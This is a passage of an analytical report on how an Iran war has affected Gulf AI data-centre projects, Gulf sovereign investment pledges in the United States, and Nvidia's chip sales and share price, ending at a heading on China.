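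Nvidia's statement is weak evidence about the risk of owning a data centre in the Gulf, because Nvidia gets paid when it sells the chips and the buyer carries most of the risk after that. Nvidia also made the statement before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) says his resignation could cause trouble for the region's technology sector. Six months after the attacks, AWS was telling customers to move their data to other regions.

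Construction is better evidence than statements, and it continued. Satellite images showed work advancing on Stargate UAE during the fighting, according to Just Security, and Khazna has now finished the first 200 megawatts. But a developer can sensibly finish a half-built project that it would no longer start, as long as it expects the finished building to be worth more than the remaining cost.

Decisions made since the war began are more informative, and several of them favour the Gulf. A week after the first strikes, Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion partnership with Qatar, although part of that money will go abroad. In Saudi Arabia, Humain sought a builder for its Riyadh site in October and borrowed for chips and grid connections in November. Most of these projects have state funding. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues in *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand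 AI plans* (2026) that Iran wanted to create hesitation and failed, because the fundamentals of the Gulf's AI push have not changed. He seems to be right about the Gulf governments. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute in London agrees that the incentives to build remain, but adds "for now" (RUSI's *Iran and the Middle East*).

OpenAI, the largest American tenant, has been more hesitant. It was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, or about a gigawatt, but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Journal described the deal as apparently paused, and OpenAI did not respond to its questions, according to ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). But OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress"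 in the UAE.

The war may not be the only reason OpenAI has not signed a lease. Nine months passed between the announcement of the campus and the first strikes, and for most of that time nobody knew how many chips Washington would allow. But licences stopped being an obstacle for OpenAI in July and it had still not signed two months later, so it presumably did not want the space badly.

The plan to disperse the campus is the clearest change the war has caused. The original design put the whole campus on one site of 26 square kilometres. Reuters' sources expect only the first phase to stay there, with added protection from air attack. G42 said work was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review. The redesign could easily turn out to be a delay, a cutback or both.

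### Whether American data centres bring American protection

When the Gulf states signed their AI deals in 2025, some observers thought those states were partly seeking American protection. The United States has long defended the Gulf because of its oil. If American companies kept tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips there, Washington would have a new reason to defend it after oil became less important. For a Gulf government, that protection could justify a data centre with a poor financial return.

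The argument holds only if Iran avoids American data centres for fear of the response or the United States defends them well enough to keep them running. Iran did not avoid them. Amazon's sites were among its first targets, and it struck in Bahrain again in July after months of American military action. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that American ties made the sites more attractive targets, because Washington treated investment in them as a loyalty test and then also used them for military purposes.

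American protection did not keep Amazon's sites running either. Bahrain and the UAE both host American forces, yet AWS lost its entire Bahrain region. An Iranian drone also killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. By June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). Just Security points out that the AI deals also did not stop the United States from starting a war that exposed the Gulf to retaliation, which seems to me the strongest objection to the theory.

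The war is still consistent with a weaker version of the argument, that Washington might try harder to defend a $30 billion campus than the sites Iran hit, which were ordinary cloud data centres from before the 2025 deals. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, but there are no reports that it has hit the site. Fear of the American response could explain that, but so could good air defences or the buildings still being empty. The alliance has also benefited the UAE in other ways. Domino Theory reports that the Commerce Department cited the country's wartime cooperation when it loosened the chip rules.

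Emirati planners don't seem to be counting on the presence of American tenants to deter missile attacks. They are adding their own interceptors, considering mountain sites and spreading the campus across the country.

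## Gulf money and the promise to invest in the United States

Gulf governments can keep building data centres during a war partly because state funds pay for many of them. These funds also invest heavily in American AI. In its May 2025 agreement with Washington, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres as large as the ones it builds at home. The published terms set no deadline, and official statistics record far less Gulf investment in the United States than the headline pledges suggest.

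### The funds

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, and the Gulf's funds mostly hold proceeds from oil and gas. Alexander, a fellow at Rice University's Baker Institute, puts their combined assets at more than $5 trillion. In 2024, capital outflows from the six Gulf monarchies were $313 billion, or 13% of their economic output.

AI companies want Gulf money because even the largest are struggling to pay for their plans. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together projected $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than four times what they spent in 2023. The industry is also borrowing heavily.

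In Abu Dhabi, G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala created MGX to invest in AI, with a target portfolio of $100 billion. MGX also owns Khazna jointly with G42, so it leases out data centres at home as well as investing abroad. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns Humain. The Qatar Investment Authority had already made sizeable AI investments before it launched Qai in December 2025. The Kuwait Investment Authority puts large sums into data centres overseas, while AI ventures in Kuwait have struggled, according to Just Security.

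### Who pays for what

The Abu Dhabi campus has the usual structure. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, G42 builds the site, and American companies operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them. The Gulf owner earns rent, and the American tenants earn what their customers pay for computing. Because the operators are American, the U.S. government can regulate them directly.

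This structure can leave the American side paying most of the cost. A 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE costs very roughly $4 billion, including about $920 million for the building. If the tenant brings its own chips, the Gulf owner pays less than a quarter of the total. Whoever buys the chips, much of that money goes to Nvidia, so a large part of the spending on a Gulf data centre returns to the United States.

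American companies have also invested in the region. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 in 2024. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, lists a $5.3 billion deal with Amazon's cloud division in Saudi Arabia and a $10 billion joint investment there by Google Cloud and the PIF.

Humain depends more on loans. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund provided $1.2 billion in January 2026 for Humain's first 250 megawatts, according to Alexander. At the Saudi building price of $11.3 per watt, the buildings alone would cost about $2.8 billion, so Humain would need about $1.6 billion from other sources, plus the cost of chips.

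Some Gulf investors also own part of their future tenants. MGX holds shares in OpenAI, which is supposed to rent space in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia paid $3 billion in January 2026 for 1.2% of xAI, for which Humain plans to build 500 megawatts of data centre capacity. An investor that owns shares in its tenant has more influence over where the tenant rents space. But if demand for AI falls, the investor could lose both the rent and much of the value of its shares.

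### What the UAE has to match

The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Under that wording, the American data centres must at least match the UAE's in size and computing power. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* describes the commitment as an equivalent investment, which would mean matching the dollars spent.

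The definition of investing affects the cost more than that difference does. Suppose that, for the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati side pays $1.84 billion for the buildings and American tenants bring about $6.2 billion of chips and other computing equipment. The table uses Phoenix building prices for the American half.

| What counts as a match | Emirati spending in the United States | For each dollar spent on the Abu Dhabi buildings |
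|---|---|---|
| A new 200-megawatt data centre, including the chips | About $8.1 billion | $4.40 |
| New buildings for 200 megawatts, with a tenant's chips | About $2 billion | $1.07 |
| A share in data centres that already exist | The price of the share, with no new construction | No fixed amount |

The case in the last row could happen. In October 2025, MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority joined a consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 gigawatts of capacity, in a deal that valued it at $40 billion. The whole Abu Dhabi campus is also supposed to reach 5 gigawatts. If all of Aligned's capacity counts, the UAE had matched the entire campus seven months before the first chips under the framework arrived there. The money went to Aligned's previous owners and the purchase added no computing power, although the new owners may finance more sites.

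The promise also has no published schedule. The UAE could build the American half first, at the same time or years later. The American investment is compared with data centres "in the UAE", which, read literally, suggests that the UAE owes nothing for a site it has only announced. If the war delays the later phases in Abu Dhabi, it could therefore delay the American investment too.

The White House also doesn't name anyone to check compliance. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register doesn't make access to chips conditional on matching, and the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned the promise only in its press release. The nearest thing to an audit is a progress report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reviewed with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala. It showed the UAE well ahead of its first-year investment targets, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Investments Deliver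 Across Key US Sectors*, an article published on an Emirati promotional site. The progress report covered the wider investment pledge, and Mubadala is one of the investors behind that pledge.

Before July, the Commerce Department could enforce the promise by holding back licences, and it reportedly did so in 2025. It has less power over approved buyers now that they don't need licences. It can still refuse to extend G42's approval beyond April 2027, turn down MGX's licence applications or rewrite the rule.

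G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said that the company will match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE, according to Free Press Journal's *America Opens The Gate For Advanced Chips To G42*. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that G42 was already adding computing capacity in the United States while it negotiated for chips. The company would therefore probably have built some of the matching capacity without a promise.

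### Pledges of $3.6 trillion

The matching promise is part of a much larger UAE commitment. In March 2025 the UAE committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework, but the White House did not explain how the UAE would reach that total, according to Reuters' *UAE announces $1.4 trillion investment plan after meeting with US officials* (2025). Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025 and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. Qatar agreed to a partnership that the U.S. Department of Commerce values at at least $1.2 trillion, "including direct investment in the United States".

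These totals mix investment with trade. The $200 billion of Emirati deals that the White House announced in May 2025 included a $14.5 billion purchase of Boeing aircraft by the airline Etihad, and a $60 billion oil and gas partnership between Abu Dhabi's national oil company and three American producers, meant to create jobs in both countries. By contrast, a $4 billion aluminium smelter in Oklahoma is an investment in the United States in the ordinary sense.

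Spread evenly over ten years, the UAE's pledge comes to $140 billion a year. Foreign investors spent a total of $232.2 billion to buy, start or expand American businesses in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States* (2026). If the pledge consisted entirely of such investment, the UAE alone would have to spend 60% of that total every year.

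Spread over ten years, the three pledges would come to $360 billion a year, more than the $313 billion of capital that left the six Gulf monarchies for all destinations in 2024. The funds could add more than $313 billion a year to their American investments by selling assets elsewhere, but the pledges are plausible only if ordinary trade makes up a large part of them.

Companies announced more than $100 billion of investment and trade deals between the United States and the UAE in the year after President Trump's visit, according to US-UAE Business Council figures in Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026). The UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* counts 39 major deals in 2025 worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". The embassy's period includes the visit, which may explain much of the difference. Both totals count announced deals, so neither shows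 how much money has arrived.

### The trillion dollars already invested

In the July 2026 rule, BIS described the UAE as a source of foreign direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion", a figure that the official statistics don't support.

Direct investment means owning at least 10% of a business, enough to have some say in running it. The White House's fact sheet put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, about 3% of the amount in the rule. Growth since then can't explain the gap, because direct investment from all countries rose by $266 billion in 2025, to $5.86 trillion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026).

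Most Gulf money in the United States is in shares and bonds, which the Treasury Department's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) counts separately.

| Country | Headline pledge | US securities, June 2024 | US securities, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $1.4 trillion | $293 billion | $333 billion |
| Saudi Arabia | About $1 trillion | $368 billion | $361 billion |
| Qatar | At least $1.2 trillion | $72 billion | $82 billion |
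| Kuwait | None of this kind | $437 billion | $495 billion |

Adding the UAE's securities to its direct investment gives about $370 billion, a little over a third of the figure in the rule. This total leaves out some property and some securities held through other countries. The Treasury assigns securities to the country where the holder is resident, so shares that an Abu Dhabi fund owns through a Cayman Islands company can count as Caymanian. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest fund, has an estimated $1.2 trillion worldwide, so Emirati assets of every kind in the United States could conceivably total a trillion dollars. The UAE's ambassador has spoken of "a trillion dollars already invested" (UAE Embassy), but even if he is right, most of it is not direct investment.

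Qatar's direct investment in the United States was smaller still, at $4.0 billion at the end of 2025, and only $13 million flowed in during the year of the $1.2 trillion announcement, according to SelectUSA (2026), the Commerce Department's investment promotion programme. These figures count each business under the country of its ultimate owner, so they should include money routed through another country. Kuwait holds more American securities than any of its neighbours, but its direct investment was just $844 million by the same measure (SelectUSA).

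*Mapping Qatar's $400 Billion Footprint in the United States* (Ecanow, 2026) gives a total for Qatari money that is a hundred times the direct investment figure. The study, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds up individual transactions, most of them from the past decade. This method includes deals that the official categories miss, but it can also include assets that Qatar has since sold.

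The securities table mostly covers the year before the pledges, so it gives a baseline but can't show whether the Gulf states are keeping them. Emirati holdings rose by $40 billion in that year, with much of the increase probably due to rising share prices. Saudi holdings fell by $7 billion even though American shares went up.

### Data centres abroad

MGX helped found Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States, and planned to invest about $7 billion in it, according to *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026). It also joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a venture to raise $30 billion, mostly for American infrastructure, and Kuwait's fund later joined the venture. Damac, a private Dubai developer, has promised at least $20 billion for 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States over four years. An investment arm of Mubadala co-led a $1.375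 billion funding round for the American data centre company Crusoe, according to the US-UAE Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026).

Other Abu Dhabi money goes into electricity. The state fund ADQ, since merged into a new fund, formed a partnership with an American energy investor and planned to invest up to $12.5 billion in power for American data centres. This may add more computing capacity than buying an existing data centre operator, because new power plants can relieve the power shortage that delays many American sites.

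In France, MGX is working with the state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral on a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. Alexander gives its cost as about $10 billion and notes earlier reports that MGX might invest up to $60 billion in French data centres. Ten billion dollars is about $7 per watt, too little to cover the whole campus with its chips. At $4 billion per 100 megawatts, a fully equipped campus would cost $56 billion, so the larger figure may be closer to the final cost. Just Security reported in July 2026 that MGX had recently increased its commitment.

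Qatar is investing mainly through a $20 billion partnership between Qai and Brookfield. Alexander suggests that this means several gigawatts of data centres in Qatar, but that is possible only if somebody else buys the chips. If it also had to cover chips, $20 billion would pay for about 500 megawatts, less than Qatar needs to use its full allowance of 300,000 chips.

Neither MGX's French campus nor Qai's project beside the Drax power station in England counts towards a pledge to invest in the United States. France and Britain are close US allies, and their companies can generally buy advanced chips without a licence, so a Gulf fund can own AI data centres there without negotiating a chip allowance for its own country.

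Stakes in AI companies have so far been more profitable than buildings. Mubadala bought $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX in March 2024, and by early 2026 they were worth about ten times as much. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority later invested in Anthropic directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to working with undemocratic governments on AI, but told staff that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. Alexander estimates the Gulf's combined holdings in the major AI companies at tens of billions of dollars. These include stakes in some of America's competitors, with a PIF subsidiary investing in Mistral and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority in the Chinese company MiniMax.

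### Does chip access attract capital or pay for it?

Relaxed export controls could draw capital towards the Gulf, or Washington could offer them in exchange for Gulf investment in the United States. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* predicted that the 2025 deals would finance data centres both in the Gulf and "back home" in the United States.

There is good evidence that Washington used chip exports to bargain for investment. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld approvals until the UAE acted on its pledges, and the White House presented the AI agreement as support for the $1.4 trillion commitment. Hussain recommends that the United States limit its chip restrictions on the UAE to secure finance for American data centres. The UAE's help in the war may also have influenced the licences. Critics allege that its investment in a Trump family business did too, which both governments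 deny.

Much of the money would probably have come without the chip agreement. Abu Dhabi's funds invested in Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and MGX joined Stargate in January 2025, months before the agreement. Kuwait is stronger evidence, because its fund helped buy Aligned and joined the BlackRock venture even though the country has no known chip allowance. Gulf investors evidently want American AI assets for their returns. The matching promise may still have made the UAE invest sooner or choose data centres over other assets.

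There is also little evidence that chips attract outside capital to the Gulf. Microsoft invested in G42 before the controls were relaxed, and OpenAI had still not signed its Abu Dhabi lease in September 2026. Better access to chips has had a real effect, but mainly by letting Gulf states spend their own money at home on projects they already wanted.

The July rule will help separate the two explanations. Approved Emirati buyers no longer need to win each licence, so investment should slow if it was mainly a payment for chips. The first full-year figures for new direct investment in 2026 are due in June 2027.

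### Oil revenue and the cost of the war

Before the war, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE government to run surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years, according to Alexander. That is about $32 billion a year, less than a quarter of the $140 billion a year implied by the UAE's pledge to invest in the United States. Even in peacetime, the rest would have had to come from investment returns, asset sales, borrowing and private companies' purchases.

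The war could raise or lower those surpluses. Higher oil prices help countries that can still export, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar and Kuwait have no such route, so they could lose sales while prices are high. All four countries also have to pay for air defence and repairs, which leaves less money for data centres, although their funds still receive dividends and can sell shares.

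Saudi Arabia is the least able to fund all its plans at once. It has less wealth per person than the UAE, Qatar or Kuwait, and its holdings of American securities were already shrinking before the war. Humain's search for outside investors suggests that the PIF can't or won't pay for the whole programme. Abu Dhabi is better placed, and Al Mubarak promised to speed up investment in the United States "despite regional and macroeconomic challenges", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment*.

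If money runs short, the funds may protect their foreign investments first. A data centre in Texas or near Paris is out of range of Iranian missiles and earns income that doesn't depend on the strait. Investing abroad may also continue to look more attractive than building at home, according to Just Security. But a government that urgently needed cash would probably sell the funds' American shares, which are much easier to sell than a half-built campus.

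## Sales, supply limits and share prices of American chipmakers

Most of the money spent on a Gulf data centre pays for chips and the equipment around them, and Nvidia supplies most of those chips. The relaxed controls could bring Nvidia billions of dollars in sales a year, but that would be a small share of its revenue. Even if buyers in Qatar used their whole allowance of 300,000 chips, the equipment would cost about as much as Nvidia takes in as revenue in 19 days. While chips are scarce, many of the new sales would replace sales to other customers.

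### What the permitted chips would sell for

The average annual value of an export deal is roughly the number of chips times the price per chip, divided by the length of the deal in years. The price is hard to determine because large buyers negotiate in private and the price of a "chip" may cover a single processor or its share of a complete system.

Press reports valued the 35,000 chips in each of the November 2025 approvals at about $1 billion:

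$1 billion ÷ 35,000 ≈ $28,600 per chip

At that price, Qatar's 300,000 chips would cost $8.6 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce values them at "tens of billions of dollars", which must mean at least $20 billion, or about $67,000 per chip.

The department is probably counting complete systems, with the racks, storage, cabling and network that the chips need. The data centre in the Carnegie model costs very roughly $4 billion. Without the building, about $3.1 billion is left for 39,000 chips and their equipment:

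$3.1 billion ÷ 39,000 ≈ $79,000 per chip

Qatar's allowance would then cost $23.7 billion, which fits the department's description. The cost per chip could be anywhere from $55,000 to $94,000, because the building's share of the total is uncertain. Humain's loan of up to $293 million for 25 megawatts of chips works out to only $23,000 to $35,000 per chip, if each needs two to three kilowatts, but the loan may cover only part of the equipment.

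| Permission or plan | Chips | At $28,600 each | At $79,000 each | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain, November 2025 approvals | 70,000 | $2.0 billion | $5.5 billion | No published period |
| Qatar, through 2028 | 300,000 | $8.6 billion | $23.7 billion | $4.1 billion to $11.3 billion |
| UAE, reported allowance for one year | 500,000 | $14.3 billion | $39.5 billion | $14.3 billion to $39.5 billion |
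| Humain's three-year plan | 600,000 | $17.1 billion | $47.4 billion | $5.7 billion to $15.8 billion |

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, or $1.27 billion a day, so a $1 billion order for 35,000 chips is less than one day's revenue. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). That is nearly as much as Qatar's whole allowance would cost at the higher price.

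Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would bring its revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 to $424 billion. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that management expects growth of roughly 75% the following year. Revenue would then be about $740 billion, and sales of the UAE's full reported allowance would make up 2% to 5% of it.

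The UAE doesn't have the data centres for that many chips. Its new ones in Abu Dhabi and Ajman have power for about 150,000, and the Saudi company Humain plans to install around 27,000 with Nvidia. If Nvidia supplied all of these chips in the next fiscal year, the sales would total between $5 billion and $14 billion, or about 1% to 2% of its revenue. Part of the higher figure would go to server makers and other suppliers.

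Sales to American cloud companies for Gulf data centres also complicate the estimate, because they add to Nvidia's total only if those companies lack the power or space to use the same chips elsewhere. If Microsoft sends 10,000 chips to Abu Dhabi that it would otherwise have installed in Texas, Nvidia sells no extra chips. Two thirds of Qatar's allowance is for data centres that American companies operate, and most of the UAE's was reportedly for buyers other than G42.

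### AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm

The Gulf matters more to Nvidia's smaller competitors, because a single customer there can change their results.

Humain, AMD and Cisco plan up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. When AMD and Humain announced their partnership in May 2025, they put the cost of 500 megawatts at up to $10 billion. At that rate, a gigawatt would cost up to $20 billion, or $5 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. The project could therefore be worth up to a seventh of AMD's 2025 revenue ($34.6 billion) each year, minus what Humain spends on buildings and other suppliers' equipment. But Humain's known licence covers only as much computing power as about 70 megawatts of Nvidia chips provide, so most of these sales still need US approval.

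Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker, has depended on the Gulf far more than Nvidia has. Its 2024 prospectus showed that G42 provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Cerebras installed much of the equipment G42 bought in the United States, where it needed no export licence, and has since signed a large contract with OpenAI. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which could still matter much more to Cerebras than to Nvidia.

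Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, chose Humain as the first customer for its new AI racks. In October 2025 the two companies announced plans for 200 megawatts of the racks, starting in 2026. At the AMD project's cost per megawatt, that would cost about $4 billion. Qualcomm's shares rose by about 11% that day, adding roughly $20 billion to its market value. Qualcomm also introduced the racks that day, so investors were presumably valuing its entry into data centre chips as well as the Saudi order.

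### When a new market adds no sales

Whether Gulf orders increase total sales depends on whether chipmakers can produce more chips. An AI chip needs a processor, usually made by TSMC, and stacks of very fast memory. It also needs *advanced packaging*, in which a manufacturer joins the processor and memory on one base so that data can move quickly between them. A shortage of any of these limits the number of finished chips.

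Suppose a chipmaker can produce 100 chips a year. Each costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000. Its existing customers would buy 110. The US government then allows sales to Gulf buyers, who order five.

| | Gulf buyers get | Others get | Price | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 | 100 | $30,000 | $3.00 million | $2.25 million |
| Output fixed, price unchanged | 5 | 95 | $30,000 | $3.00 million | $2.25 million |
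| Output fixed, price rises | 5 | 95 | $31,000 | $3.10 million | $2.35 million |
| Output grows | 5 | 100 | $30,000 | $3.15 million | $2.36 million |

If output is fixed and the price does not change, the chipmaker gains nothing, and its other customers wait longer for five of their chips. If it raises the price by $1,000, it earns almost as much extra profit as it would from making five more chips, because raising the price adds no production costs. The other customers then pay more and still get fewer chips. The world's computing power increases only if output grows.

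This example also shows why a sale can matter a great deal to a Gulf buyer but very little to Nvidia. G42 needs the chips to fill its building, but Nvidia can sell them to another waiting customer.

### Which case fits 2026

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% for the next fiscal year and said the forecast was limited by supply, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. The forecast implied revenue of close to $700 billion, while analysts had expected around $570 billion.

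An analyst on Nvidia's August earnings call asked which shortage was worst. According to the Chinese summary in *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call, management answered that every part of the supply chain had to expand together. Nvidia had secured enough supply for 70% growth, but demand was far higher.

By November it had raised the forecast to 75%. Five percentage points are worth about $21 billion in sales, more than the Gulf is likely to buy in the same year. Nvidia could probably have sold those extra chips without any Gulf customers.

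Nvidia's profit margins suggest that it has mostly rationed chips instead of raising prices. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.9%, 75.0% and 74.8% in the three quarters to October. If Nvidia had raised prices much faster than its costs, the margin should have risen. Changes in the mix of products could hide some price increases, but the figures best match the example with fixed output and an unchanged price.

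Nvidia expects a margin of only 71% to 72% in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. Shilov adds that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. Some of the gains from scarcity therefore seem to be going to Nvidia's suppliers.

Output can grow over a longer period. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, and its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Some of its supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. Suppliers with orders like these can justify building new factories.

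Suppliers already have good reason to expand quickly, so a few billion dollars of Gulf orders would hardly change their plans. Most of the chips that reach Abu Dhabi in 2027 would probably have gone to other buyers otherwise. Later deliveries are more likely to add to total sales, because suppliers will have had time to catch up with demand.

There is some evidence that demand is weaker than the queue suggests. Tunguz (2026), an investor, points out that Nvidia has been helping its customers pay. Its sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% in the quarter to July, while sales to other customers grew by 25%. Over the same period, the average time customers took to pay rose from 45 to 60 days. Nvidia also held $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and small cloud companies that buy its chips.

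Nvidia may have a good reason to help customers pay for its chips, even though a company with far more orders than chips should not normally need to. Several hyperscalers design their own chips, and Nvidia would rather not depend on them. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, has responded to fears of an AI bubble by pointing to growth among other customers, according to Fortune (2026). Purchases by this group, in which Nvidia includes state-backed buyers, reached $47.5 billion in the quarter to October, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. Nvidia doesn't publish the Gulf's share, and Microsoft's chips for the UAE would presumably count as sales to a hyperscaler.

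Gulf buyers are attractive to Nvidia because G42 can draw on Abu Dhabi's wealth instead of Nvidia's credit. If demand elsewhere fell, supply would no longer limit Nvidia's sales, and Gulf orders would add to them. Access to the Gulf is therefore worth more to Nvidia in a slump than during a chip shortage. However, the same slump would hurt the Gulf funds' own AI investments, so Nvidia couldn't fully rely on Gulf orders to replace lost sales.

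### How an event study works

Share prices offer another way to estimate what the relaxations are worth. If investors learn that a company will earn more than they expected, its shares should rise immediately. An *event study* measures how much of the rise was due to the news by subtracting the movement one would have expected without it:

Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

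Here β is how many per cent the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from the months before the event. Suppose a share has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero. If the market rises by 1% and the share by 4%, the abnormal return is 2.5%.

The abnormal return then has to be larger than its usual daily variation. If Nvidia's typically varies by 2% on days without important news, a researcher would want to see about 4% before ruling out chance. Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion on 23 November 2026, so an export deal would have to add about $160 billion to its value to be noticeable.

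The Qatar deal is far too small for that. Suppose Nvidia receives the full $23.7 billion, every sale is extra, and the sales need no additional overheads. With a gross margin of 72% and a tax rate of 17%, the profit is:

$23.7 billion × 0.72 × 0.83 ≈ $14 billion

That is about 0.35% of Nvidia's market value, even on these generous assumptions. An event study could therefore find no share-price reaction to a deal worth billions of dollars.

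### Four announcements and their share prices

On 13 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, Humain announced its first order from Nvidia. Nvidia's shares rose by about 5.6% that day, and the Nasdaq Composite index rose by about 1.6%. If Nvidia's shares typically move 1.5 times as much as the index (a β of 1.5), the market's rise accounts for about 2.4 percentage points of the gain. The remaining 3.2 points (the abnormal return) were worth almost $100 billion for a company then valued at about $3 trillion. The UAE's reported chip allowance alone would justify that increase only if investors expected about four years of full use, with all the money going to Nvidia and every sale being one it would not otherwise have made.

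Investors had other reasons to buy. BIS announced on the same day that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which affected sales to well over a hundred countries. The day before, the United States and China had agreed to cut tariffs, and investors may still have been reacting to that. The 3.2% rise in May is the best sign of a Gulf effect among the four dates, but it is weak evidence because a move of that size could also be chance.

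In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the 70,000 chips for G42 and Humain on the day Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $57 billion (Kress, *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Nvidia's shares fell by about 3% the next day while the Nasdaq Composite fell by about 2%, so the abnormal return was roughly zero. By the same calculation as for Qatar, the chips would bring at most $3.3 billion in profit, less than 0.1% of Nvidia's value at the time.

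The July 2026 rule for the UAE came out on the day President Trump declared the ceasefire with Iran over. His declaration could move the whole market, and it made the Gulf a riskier customer. The rule's direct value to Nvidia may be tiny. If it brings $12 billion of sales forward by six months, Nvidia gains only half a year's return on about $7 billion of profit, or roughly $200 million at a 6% annual return. The rule is worth much more only if buyers order more chips in total.

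On 23 November 2026, the day of the Qatar announcement, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive who had resigned on 12 November. The board's chairman had attributed the resignation to "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", and the board had rejected Huang's offer to return days earlier. Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the board changed its mind after President Trump pressed for his reinstatement.

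Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher at $165.57, still far below their October peak of $239.24. The company gained nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (Hilotin, 2026). That gain is about 70 times the most that Qatar's allowance could plausibly add to Nvidia's profits, so we can't infer anything about the Qatar deal from the share price.

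Subtracting the market's movement doesn't solve the problem, because Nvidia is one of the largest members of the Nasdaq 100. The index was up 7.2% before trading opened, according to *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026). If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, its own 31% rise at that point would account for about three of those 7.2 percentage points. An event study would need an index that excludes Nvidia and, preferably, other companies whose shares rose because of Huang's return.

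### What Huang's absence meant for Gulf sales

Huang was the main promoter of *sovereign AI*, the idea that every country should own AI infrastructure, and he knew several Gulf leaders personally. While Huang was absent, Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain would survive because they were based on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the researchers behind the Carnegie model, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check customers more carefully and announce fewer new deals.

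The prediction about new deals soon looked doubtful. Dow Jones reported that, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced plans for partners to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel.

More careful checks still seem likely. Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Justice Department is investigating over possible export violations. President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, as Huamani and Madhani report. Congress is still investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. If those investigations make officials more cautious about licences, buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar would be affected before the approved buyers in the UAE, who don't need licences.

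### China as a comparison

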